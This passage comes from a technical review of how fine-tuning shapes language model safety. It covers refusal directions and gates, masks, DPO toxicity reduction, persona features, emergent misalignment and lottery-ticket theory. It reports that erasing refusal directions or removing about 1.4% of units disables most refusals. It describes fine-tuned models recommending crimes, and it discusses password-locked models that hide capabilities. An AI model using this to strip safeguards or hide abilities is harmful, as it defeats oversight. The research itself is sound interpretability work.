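Such a set of mixtures is a cone. Control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms, because layers are nonlinear and erasing one direction early in the network can weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if erasing either one leaves the other as prominent as before in the activations at every layer. They trained directions to meet this condition and found several that affected refusal, though each additional one tended to have less effect. Since they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, they may have missed other mechanisms.

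Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is too vague to answer or a task is beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of non-compliance, including these and refusals of harmful requests, in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The directions for these eleven kinds were clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. In the Gemma model, every direction pushed refusals above 90% for both harmful and harmless requests.

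The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. A direction derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while directions derived from harmful requests produced moral or legal objections. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into finer features and found a core set that many kinds of refusal share, plus others tied to a particular topic or style. Erasing the safety direction also left about 30–50% of refusals in the non-safety categories in place.

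This looks more like one shared output with several triggers than a single switch. The refusal direction also can't be the whole gate. Adding it makes a model refuse nearly everything, so some earlier part of the network must normally determine when it appears.

### From recognising harm to refusing

Recognising harm and refusing appear to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes work by Jiachen Zhao and others that extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from different positions in the prompt. A model could still represent a request as harmful when it failed to refuse.

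Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured how later training affects each step. They compared 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion weights with their chat versions. To measure recognition, they trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the output of each attention part and each MLP. To measure refusal, they calculated how far each output shifted the odds towards words typical of refusals and away from words typical of compliance. They then subtracted the average shift on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a part that pushed equally towards refusal on every prompt would score zero.

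The probes already worked on the base models, and later training did not systematically improve them, but the harm-selective push from the MLPs grew in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive push before later training and 64% afterwards. In models that reason before answering, the push stayed weak during reasoning and jumped just before the answer began. Weng and colleagues had formatted the prompts differently for base and chat models, but the increase persisted in all six pairs they compared on identical inputs.

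These measurements are the best evidence for the gate view in real models, because they suggest that training mainly strengthened the link between recognising harm and refusing. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, and the chat models' later training covered much more than safety.

It is less clear that the gate is small. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) uses "gate" for a component that influences whether a later process begins but may not contain the whole policy. Frank looked for one in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using harmful requests and politically sensitive ones. In each model, the best candidate was an attention head (one of several units running in parallel in an attention layer) near the middle of the network. Switching it off weakened the contribution of 10 of the 14 later heads tested.

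However, removing the candidate head barely changed behaviour. In Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 33 refusals in 33 answers from the intact model and 32 in 33 without the head. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced the count to 8. A similarly broad intervention in Gemma-2-2B prevented only one refusal in 30. A single head may therefore help to start a refusal, but control over the final answer is spread more widely.

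The gate's location is also unsettled. Weng and colleagues found that MLPs pushed towards refusal more strongly than attention in every chat model they tested. Frank, using different prompts and a different measure, attributed only about 23% of the direct effect in Qwen3-8B to MLPs. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) gives both a role. It distinguishes attention heads that detect harmful words, heads that write the refusal signal during the answer, and a set of safety neurons.

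### A decision to fulfil or refuse

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reduce the gate to a single choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it. They argue that a model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge and reasoning, so safety fine-tuning only has to teach it to make that choice, along with a few standard ways of refusing.

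Li and Kim first compared a model's activations on a harmful question with its activations on the same question followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer. In models with safety training, the activations on the question alone were closer to those with the refusal. In models trained only to follow instructions, they were closer to those with the compliant answer. Li and Kim describe this evidence as necessary but not sufficient, since safety training may also make subtler changes.

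If the decision is so simple, a small part of the network should be enough to make it. Li and Kim scored every unit, meaning a neuron or a channel, by multiplying the variance of its activation by the squared size of its outgoing weights, once with safety prompts and once with general tasks. They also removed groups of units to see what each group contributed. They found that safety-critical units matter mainly for safety, utility-critical units mainly for general tasks, complex units for both, and redundant units for neither. The last two columns of the table are for Llama 3, which gave harmful answers 15.5% of the time and averaged 61.2% on general tasks when intact.

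| Kind of unit | Share of Llama 2 7B Chat | Share of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Harmful answers after removal | General score after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 1.4% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 6.8% | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 6.6% | 12.5% | 60.8% |
| Complex | 70.6% | 85.2% | – | – |

Removing 1.4% of the units disabled most refusals and lowered scores on general tasks by 3.6 points. Li and Kim say that safety relies on these units but is not "constructed by" them. The complex units, which make up most of both models, also contribute to safety, and a gate could depend on them to recognise harm.

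Li and Kim tested whether freezing units would protect safety while a model learned something else. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, raised the share of highly harmful answers from 0.3% to 18.8%. The share rose only to 10.6% when they froze the safety-critical units and the top 6% of complex units, and to 9.0% when they froze all the complex units too. Freezing protected Llama 3 less, even though they also froze its first 12 layers. Its share rose from 3% to 37.2% without freezing, and to 28.2% and 23.6% with the same two sets of units frozen.

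Freezing helped, but it prevented only about half of the damage in Llama 2 and less in Llama 3. Both settings also froze complex units, so the results don't show how much protection the safety-critical units give by themselves. The stronger setting froze about 72% of Llama 2's units, so it is a poor test of a small gate.

In another experiment, Li and Kim trained only the redundant 20% of the original Llama 7B model on general instructions. The resulting model scored at least as well as a fully fine-tuned version on a test of helpfulness, but worse on a broad test of knowledge. As with the null-space update, capacity the model was barely using could hold new behaviour, though the experiment did not involve safety training.

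A two-way decision suits outright refusal better than other kinds of safe behaviour, because a model needs more than a classifier and a few stock phrases to give a partial or carefully limited answer.

### How a gate differs from a mask

For an input x, a masked layer computes (W ⊙ M)x, with the same M every time. A layer with a gate computes something closer to

Wx + g(x)·r

where r pushes towards refusal and g(x) is near zero unless the input is harmful. The gate's weights are as fixed as the mask's zeros and ones. What varies is how strongly the gate acts.

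A fixed mask can still change behaviour on some inputs and not others, as masking the eagerness weight did in the earlier worked example. A mask can therefore expose a gate that the base model already has by removing whatever overrides it. But it cannot limit the removal to harmful inputs, and masking the eagerness weight also lowered the harmless request's score.

Harmless inputs are therefore a good way to distinguish a gate from a mask. A gate should leave their processing almost unchanged, while a mask removes whatever the missing parts contributed. In the artificial language, the safety update had almost no effect on safe inputs, as expected of a gate. Removing parts of a fine-tuned model is less informative. Li and Kim disabled refusals this way, but Yu and colleagues did the same in base models without safety fine-tuning. Such experiments show what refusal depends on now, but can't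 by themselves show whether fine-tuning added it.

Weng and colleagues' measurements give some evidence about whether a mask could explain refusal in chat models. In the base models, the MLPs in some layers pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts, and those in other layers pushed away from it, cancelling 78% of the first group's effect. After later training, they cancelled only 32%. A mask could produce that change by switching off the parts that push away. But the push towards refusal also became more specific. It was only 1.1 times as strong for refusal words as for comparable sets of unrelated words in base models, and 4.2 times as strong in chat models. Switching off the opposing parts would not obviously cause this, because the remaining parts would be no more specific than before, unless they responded differently once their inputs had changed.

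## The case for a shift across the whole network or a choice of character

Fine-tuning might instead shift the whole network or choose a persona. Unlike the mask and gate accounts, neither of these places the change in a part of the network that researchers could in principle identify, although the persona account still treats fine-tuning as a kind of selection.

### Small changes that add up

The main evidence for a network-wide shift comes from an exchange over how DPO makes a model less abusive. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. They wrote the output of each MLP as a sum over its neurons:

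MLP(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Here x is the list of activations that reaches the MLP, kᵢ determines which inputs make neuron i respond, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the activations when it responds. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into numbers just below zero. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then picked the 128 neurons whose vᵢ was most closely aligned with the probe's direction. Many of these neurons made insults and obscenities more likely.

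DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons were still there and almost unchanged, although DPO might have removed them if it worked like a mask. Every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset, a fairly consistent shift in the toxic neurons' input x, which moved the activations out of the region where those neurons respond. Intervening on just seven of these neurons brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, which shows that they still worked.

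Such small changes can matter if they are coordinated. Suppose changes to 10,000 weights each shift an activation by 0.001. If all the shifts point the same way, the total is 10, but if their signs are random, it is typically about 0.1. No small group of weights is responsible for the larger total, since undoing any hundred of the coordinated shifts would leave 99% of it.

High cosine similarity does not by itself rule out a mask, because removing weights that make up 2% of a table's squared length would still leave the similarity at about 0.99. The direction of the changes is harder to reconcile with one. In the layers just before one of the most toxic neurons, most of the v's had moved in broadly the same direction. A mask can't do this in general, because it moves positive weights down and negative weights up. (The v's actually moved against the offset. Most of these neurons were inactive,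 with outputs slightly below zero, and the negative sign turned their changes around.)

### How much a few neurons explain

In this account, the toxic neurons still matter a lot, because the offset works by keeping their activations low. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect this suppression explains. They applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, then used activation patching to set selected neurons in the original models to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explain the effect, patching them should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

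They first patched the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity. Then they patched every neuron that DPO had moved in the less toxic direction, which was 52–58% of all MLP neurons. The table gives toxicity scores on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abusive text. The scoring tool differs from the one Lee and colleagues used.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Their share of DPO's effect | All helpful neurons patched |
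| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

Yang and colleagues divided the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether a neuron's v pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. In Llama, each group contained about a quarter of the helpful neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, 90% of the helpful neurons had negative activations. Lee and colleagues' explanation concerns the neurons whose v pointed towards toxicity and whose activations were positive. Patching that whole group achieved 41% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium but at most 7% in the larger models, so the explanation fits GPT-2 Medium, the model it was based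 on, much better than the others.

Patching all four groups worked about as well as DPO, which is not very surprising because together the groups include every neuron that moved the right way and leave out those that moved the wrong way. In a more informative second experiment, Yang and colleagues used nothing from the DPO-trained models. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down according to how each neuron's v was aligned with toxicity. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though it made the models somewhat worse at reproducing the continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Tiny coordinated changes across many neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as preference training does.

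Both studies concern toxic language, much of it swearing, and neither tested refusal. Avoiding an offensive word may need only small changes in many neurons, whereas refusing requires a different kind of answer. Yang and colleagues also treated toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, most neurons no longer fitted neatly into one group.

Lee and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues found because DPO penalises drift from the frozen copy. This penalty may favour small changes across the whole network, while ordinary fine-tuning, which lacks it, can make large changes in a few places. Neither group tested this explanation.

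### Selecting a character

In the persona view, pretraining requires a model to represent differences between writers, such as whether they are careful, sarcastic or cruel, because it has to predict text by many kinds of people. Marks and colleagues describe later training as evidence about which of these characters the Assistant is. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character.

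The strictest version treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) · P(character)

Suppose a model initially gives a 98% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer, 1% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that these characters would leave a security hole in someone's code without being asked 1%, 30% and 60% of the time, respectively. After one example of such code, the probability of the honest programmer falls to 52% and that of the malicious one rises to 32%. If the user had requested flawed code for a lesson, all three characters would have been about equally likely to supply it, so the probabilities would have barely changed. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong, but it shows where the predictions come from.

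A malicious programmer would probably give malicious advice about other things too. The persona view therefore predicts that narrow training can have broad side effects, and that these depend on what the training examples imply about the character. The mask view allows for side effects too, because a removed weight may have served several purposes. But it gives no reason to expect the changes to fit a recognisable character, or the same code to have different effects depending on why the user wanted it.

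### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported side effects of this kind after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, which they named emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

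Similar side effects occur without any harmful content in the training data. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then also generated the claim that the United States has 38 states. Both behaviors fit a character living in the nineteenth century.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct answers did not cause this kind of misalignment.

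The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so damage to a refusal mechanism can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, although the training signal was only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training may draw on something already represented in the model.

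To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. This second network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and it produced 2.1 million of them. They then selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after the narrow fine-tuning. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

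The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. These results are hard to explain as damage to unrelated functions, because the features that controlled the new behaviour also represented similar characters in ordinary text.

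Wang and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, which is closer to what safety fine-tuning does. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers to the general questions fell to 0.1%, or to 0.5% when they used the same amount of correct health advice instead. Good behavior in one area thus spread to others, as bad behavior had. However, the model had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the new training may only have restored a character that earlier training had established.

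### Replications, failures and rival explanations

Later work found persona features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment in up to 62% of answers, and intervening on features in misaligned models brought their rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a pretrained model's activations partly predict which questions it will answer badly after instruction training followed by narrow fine-tuning.

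Nadaf tested whether such a structure is needed for the effect by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recording the differences in activations. Since the answers were identical, the differences reflected who was supposed to be speaking. They lay mostly along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of answers to general questions misaligned. When Nadaf erased these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, while erasing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

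Nadaf identified the directions before the harmful training began, which makes this stronger evidence than finding a feature afterward. But erasing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. The model had also been through the usual training that follows pretraining, so it is unclear whether the directions came from pretraining.

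A rival explanation, which Nadaf calls accumulation, is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour without the model needing to adopt a character. Nadaf's results favour the persona explanation overall but leave accumulation a large role. Bad data from four subjects raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128 units, and a matched mixture of harmless data raised it by 115. The model misbehaved in 26.9% of its answers after training on the bad data, compared with 1.0% after the harmless data, so the rise in log-probability mostly reflects changes that any fine-tuning causes.

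The persona view relies heavily on the finding that fine-tuning on insecure code does less damage when the code has an innocent purpose. This finding clearly failed to replicate in Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, where insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of the original pattern. Nadaf also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment largely failed to appear across open models, and work by Drake and Eberstadt in which it depended on the fine-tuning method.

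It is also doubtful that the misaligned models have a single consistent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A model with a deceptive character might behave harmfully and call itself aligned, but so might a model with no coherent character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) develops the second possibility, that harmful fine-tuning erodes a model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes repeating the harmful training while preserving the base model's answers in different personas. If the Assistant still became harmful, losing that ability would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

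Selection among existing characters doesn't seem to explain everything that later training does, either. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models. These made up under 1% of all features in one study, but they often concerned refusal, so their importance for safety may be out of proportion to their number.

Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user assigns a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's lines as well as the Assistant's. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. They also describe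 a "router" view, in which later training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to use. This mechanism would be a kind of gate, but it would choose between characters instead of between complying and refusing.

### Can a subnetwork implement a persona?

The persona view and the selection account would be compatible if a subnetwork could produce a persona's behaviour. Marks and colleagues themselves imagine that a base model contains "persona submodules" that later training modifies and connects differently. If each submodule had its own weights, choosing a character could mean choosing a subnetwork.

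The masks of Ye and colleagues provide some support, since they brought out personas in frozen models, including base models. In one test, removing weights with a mask gave Llama 3 an introverted, "feeling" personality on a questionnaire. Restoring all the weights in one early MLP table moved its feeling-to-thinking score from 17–3 to 11–9, while restoring a table in the first attention layer did not change it. This suggests that some of the removed weights mattered much more than others. But restoring any single table did not bring back the whole original personality, and at the best setting only 75% of attempted switches between personality types succeeded.

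Work on emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified a sparse set of weights involved in the misalignment caused by one kind of bad data. Removing these weights before fine-tuning often reduced the misalignment caused by other kinds, with little loss of general ability. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three attention heads at the same locations in separately misaligned models, and the activations of these heads in one model could partly replace those in another.

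Nadaf's experiments on weights provide evidence against this view. Erasing the persona directions from activations prevented misalignment, but blocking weight updates along those directions had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). In models that were already misaligned, only 0.3% of the update lay along the persona directions, and removing that part did not reduce misalignment. A persona that is easy to find in activations can evidently be hard to find in weights, although Nadaf tried only one way of translating between the two.

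Some masks can therefore plausibly push a model towards a character, but it is much less plausible that each character has its own subnetwork. Ye and colleagues' masks for opposite traits were nearly identical, and all characters presumably need the same grammar and most of the same knowledge. The characters may differ mainly in how strongly they use shared parts of the network.

A mask that brings out a character does not show that fine-tuning selects the character by masking, since adding a direction to the activations can also bring out a trait. Lee and colleagues found that DPO adds an offset to the activations in this way, through small changes in many layers. Training could therefore select a persona through a shift across the whole network. To test whether fine-tuning works more like a mask, researchers could check whether it shrinks the same weights that a mask for the resulting character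 removes.

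## What does the success of a mask prove?

If a masked network performs a new task while its weights stay frozen, the mask may have uncovered a capability the network already had, or it may have supplied some of that capability itself. Networks with random weights are a good test of whether a mask can supply capability, because they have never learned from data and so have no capabilities to uncover.

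### Masks on networks that were never trained

When Zhou and colleagues trained masks directly, instead of deriving them from a trained copy of the network, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 80% to 95.3%, with the weights left at their random starting values. Accuracy reached 98.0% when they replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for those removed. The same network with ordinarily trained weights scored 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best masked network scored 76.5%, and the same network with trained weights scored 78.3%.

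Zhou and colleagues explain this by arguing that masking is itself a kind of training. In the original lottery ticket experiments, the removed weights were often ones that training had been shrinking, so setting them to zero moved them further in the same direction. To test this, they set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. Networks pruned this way performed as well as conventionally pruned ones, or better. The opposite rule, which zeroed the weights that had moved away from zero, did worse than choosing at random.

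The result also holds on a much harder task. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, used a large image classifier, Wide ResNet-50. They gave all the weights in a layer the same size and a random sign, trained a score for each weight, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They trained nothing else, not even the final layer. The masked network correctly classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs, which come in 1,000 classes. A trained ResNet-34 with about as many weights as the mask kept also scored 73.3%. Ordinary training of the whole Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%, about five points higher.

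One random network can also perform many tasks. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) trained up to 2,500 masks for the same frozen network, each to recognise handwritten digits after a different fixed scrambling of the pixels. After 250 tasks, accuracy was 94.9%, even though the method had to infer which mask to use. In another test, they divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each. The masks averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for separately trained networks, and took up about 2% of the storage. The random weights needed almost no storage because a short seed is enough to regenerate them.

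This network's weights are the same for every task, so whatever distinguishes one skill from another must be in the masks. It would therefore be strange to say that the network already had 2,500 separate skills for reading scrambled digits. *LotteryCodec* (2025) compresses images using subnetworks of a random network, and it would be just as strange to say that the random weights already contained those images.

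### Building a network out of random weights

These results have a mathematical explanation. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved the strong lottery ticket hypothesis in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They showed that for any target network with l layers and weights of limited size, and any error ε and failure probability δ, a sufficiently wide random network with 2l layers contains a close match. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's for every input of length 1 or less. The subnetwork needs no training and has the same number of active weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

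The proof builds the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.3. The random network can imitate this with paths that run from x through a hidden neuron to the output. A path has two random weights, w going into the hidden neuron and u coming out. The theorem concerns neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the path contributes u·w·x when w·x is positive and nothing otherwise. Two paths are therefore enough:

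- one with a positive w and with u·w close to 0.3, which handles positive values of x;
- one with a negative w and with u·w close to 0.3, which handles negative values of x.

If there are enough hidden neurons, a suitable pair of paths almost certainly exists, and the mask keeps that pair and removes the others. Repeating this for every weight reproduces a whole layer of the target network. Each target layer requires two layers of the random network, so the random network must be twice as deep.

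This construction is wasteful because it relies on a single path having nearly the right value, so halving the permitted error ε roughly doubles the number of candidates needed. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) sum several paths instead. Suppose the available values are 0.62, −0.35, 0.48, −0.81 and 0.17, and the target is 0.30. The closest single value is 0.17, but −0.35 + 0.48 + 0.17 is exactly 0.30. Each additional value doubles the number of subsets, so the number of values needed grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

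For a target of width d, this reduces the required width of the random network from roughly d⁵l²/ε² to roughly d·log(dl/ε), provided that δ is at least ε. For a target with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and a permitted error of 0.01, the required width falls from 10²¹ neurons per layer to about 14,000, ignoring constant factors. Pensia and colleagues also proved that this logarithmic dependence on the error is essentially optimal, at least for two-layer networks.

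The theorem covers all targets of a given size at once. Different masks on a single random network can therefore produce good approximations of both a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests and one that gets every case wrong. In this sense, a network can contain a capability without having learned anything about it.

*Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* (Sreenivasan, Rajput and colleagues, 2021) proved a similar theorem even for networks whose weights are all randomly set to +1 or −1, apart from a rescaled last layer. The random network has to be somewhat wider and deeper than the target network. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to attention and to transformers without normalisation layers. Modern language models normally have these layers, so the proof does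 not quite cover them.

These theorems guarantee that a good mask exists, but not that anyone can find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best one. The same is true of training weights, yet gradient descent often works well. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues argue in *Double-Scoring* (2026) that finding good masks is now the main difficulty. On a test with ten kinds of clothing, two established methods that choose a mask without a full training run did little better than guessing when they removed 90% of a random network's weights. Training the scores with the paper's own method gave 82.7% accuracy with 81% of the weights removed, and took about as much computation as ordinary training.

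Choosing a mask is a way of training a network. It uses the same examples and much the same optimisation as adjusting the weights, so a mask's success doesn't by itself show that the network had the capability before the mask was chosen.

### What pretraining contributes

Even so, pretraining greatly affects how well a mask works. Mallya and colleagues measured this by training masks on three versions of ResNet-50. The first was pretrained on ImageNet, the second was pretrained on Places365 (a set of 1.8 million photographs of scenes), and the third had random weights. Each version also had a final layer trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the error rates.

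| Task | Training images | ImageNet network | Places365 network | Random network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 5,994 | 18.41% | 28.50% | 66.24% |
| Car models | 8,144 | 10.38% | 13.70% | 77.79% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 5.23% | 10.92% | 71.17% |
| Painters | 42,129 | 28.67% | 31.24% | 64.74% |
| Sketches | 16,000 | 20.09% | 23.17% | 43.75% |

Guessing among the 200 bird species would give an error rate of 99.5%, so the masked random network had learned a good deal. But it made more than three times as many errors as the ImageNet network on birds, and almost 14 times as many on flowers. These differences are the evidence that pretraining supplied something useful. The kind of pretraining also mattered, especially for birds and flowers, which resemble the animals and plants in ImageNet much more than they resemble photographs of scenes.

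The mask contributed more for sketches, where the random network with a mask made fewer errors (43.75%) than the ImageNet network with a new final layer and no mask (49.14%). For birds, the masked random network made more errors (66.24%) than the unmasked ImageNet one (29.97%). How much a successful mask reveals about pretraining therefore varies from task to task, even for the same network.

The size of the difference also depends on how well researchers can train masks on random networks. Mallya and colleagues masked a random ResNet-50 for ImageNet itself and got an error rate of 71.5%. Ramanujan and colleagues later reduced it to 31.4% on the same architecture, using a different method and a better choice of random weights. Better masking might similarly reduce the differences in the table, although ImageNet has over 600 times as many training images as the flower task. The flower task's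 2,040 examples provide little information for choosing among the possible masks. Pretraining may help partly by making a good mask easy to find with little data.

This supports a weaker conclusion than the capability claim. The ImageNet network had features useful for recognising flowers, such as shape and texture detectors, but not the skill itself. The mask and the final layer turned those features into a flower classifier.

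A random control would also make the refusal masks of Yu and colleagues easier to interpret. A language model with random weights might learn to produce one stock refusal through a mask, but it would probably do much worse at distinguishing new harmful requests from new harmless ones. If a pretrained model could make that distinction with a mask trained on the same few examples, the difference between the two models would be good evidence that most of this ability came from pretraining.

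### How much information a mask can hold

Another way to judge the evidence is to ask how much the mask itself could have contributed. If a mask covers n weights and switches off a share p of them, there are about 2^(n·H(p)) possible masks, where

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Specifying one of these masks takes about n·H(p) bits. For a model with 7 billion weights, the totals are:

| Share switched off | Bits per weight | Total bits | Storage |
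| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 7 billion | 875 MB |
| 10% | 0.469 | 3.3 billion | 410 MB |
| 1% | 0.081 | 570 million | 71 MB |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 80 million | 10 MB |

Even a mask that removes one weight in a thousand can hold 80 million bits of information, while a switch between two existing modes holds only one.

How much a successful mask proves depends on how many masks were available, as an argument that Ramanujan and colleagues use for random networks shows. If each of S subnetworks had an independent probability q of performing the task, the probability that none of them works would be (1 − q)^S. Suppose q is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Success is then practically impossible with two subnetworks, but practically certain with 2^(80 million), or about 10^(24 million). Finding a working mask among that many is therefore weak evidence that the network was prepared for the task. But if flipping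 one switch is enough, the network must already have contained nearly everything the behaviour requires, because one bit cannot specify it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied something close to a single switch, using models that showed their full ability on a task only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples could restore the ability without the password, and 512 examples were not much better than four, which could hardly have taught the whole skill. Final scores are less informative, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, because a model can start with poor results and improve with training whether the capability was hidden or missing.

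The bit counts are upper limits, however, and they can make masks look more powerful than they are. A mask chosen by coin tosses takes as many bits to store as a useful one but holds no information about the task. Fewer bits are also enough when many masks work. If one mask in a million works, the sender and receiver can share a list of random masks, and the sender needs only about 20 bits to identify the first one that works.

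Subnetworks aren't independent. Two masks that each remove 0.1% of the weights leave almost identical networks, so testing both gives little more information than testing one. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results from networks with random weights when they kept 30–70% of the weights, and their worst when they kept nearly all or nearly none. Keeping about half allows the largest number of possible masks, and a random network that keeps nearly all its weights still gives nearly random answers.

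This makes masks that remove few weights from pretrained networks more convincing. Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer questions about photographs with a mask that removed only 0.05% of the weights. That mask could still hold a lot of new information, up to about 3 million bits, or 390 kilobytes. But removing so few weights from a random network would presumably achieve very little, so the result is better evidence for existing capability than the number of bits suggests.

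Yu and colleagues' refusal masks could hold much less information, because each entry controlled a whole neuron. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and specifying a mask that keeps 0.74% of them takes about 29,000 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes. Malach and colleagues also proved that masks on neurons are less powerful than masks on individual weights. In a random network with one hidden layer, choosing neurons can do no more than training the final layer alone, and cannot efficiently reproduce even one trained neuron. These limits strengthen the case that Llama's pretrained weights already contained the means of refusing, but they don't prove it, because a stock refusal takes up far less than 3.6 kilobytes.

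### Different masks for the same task

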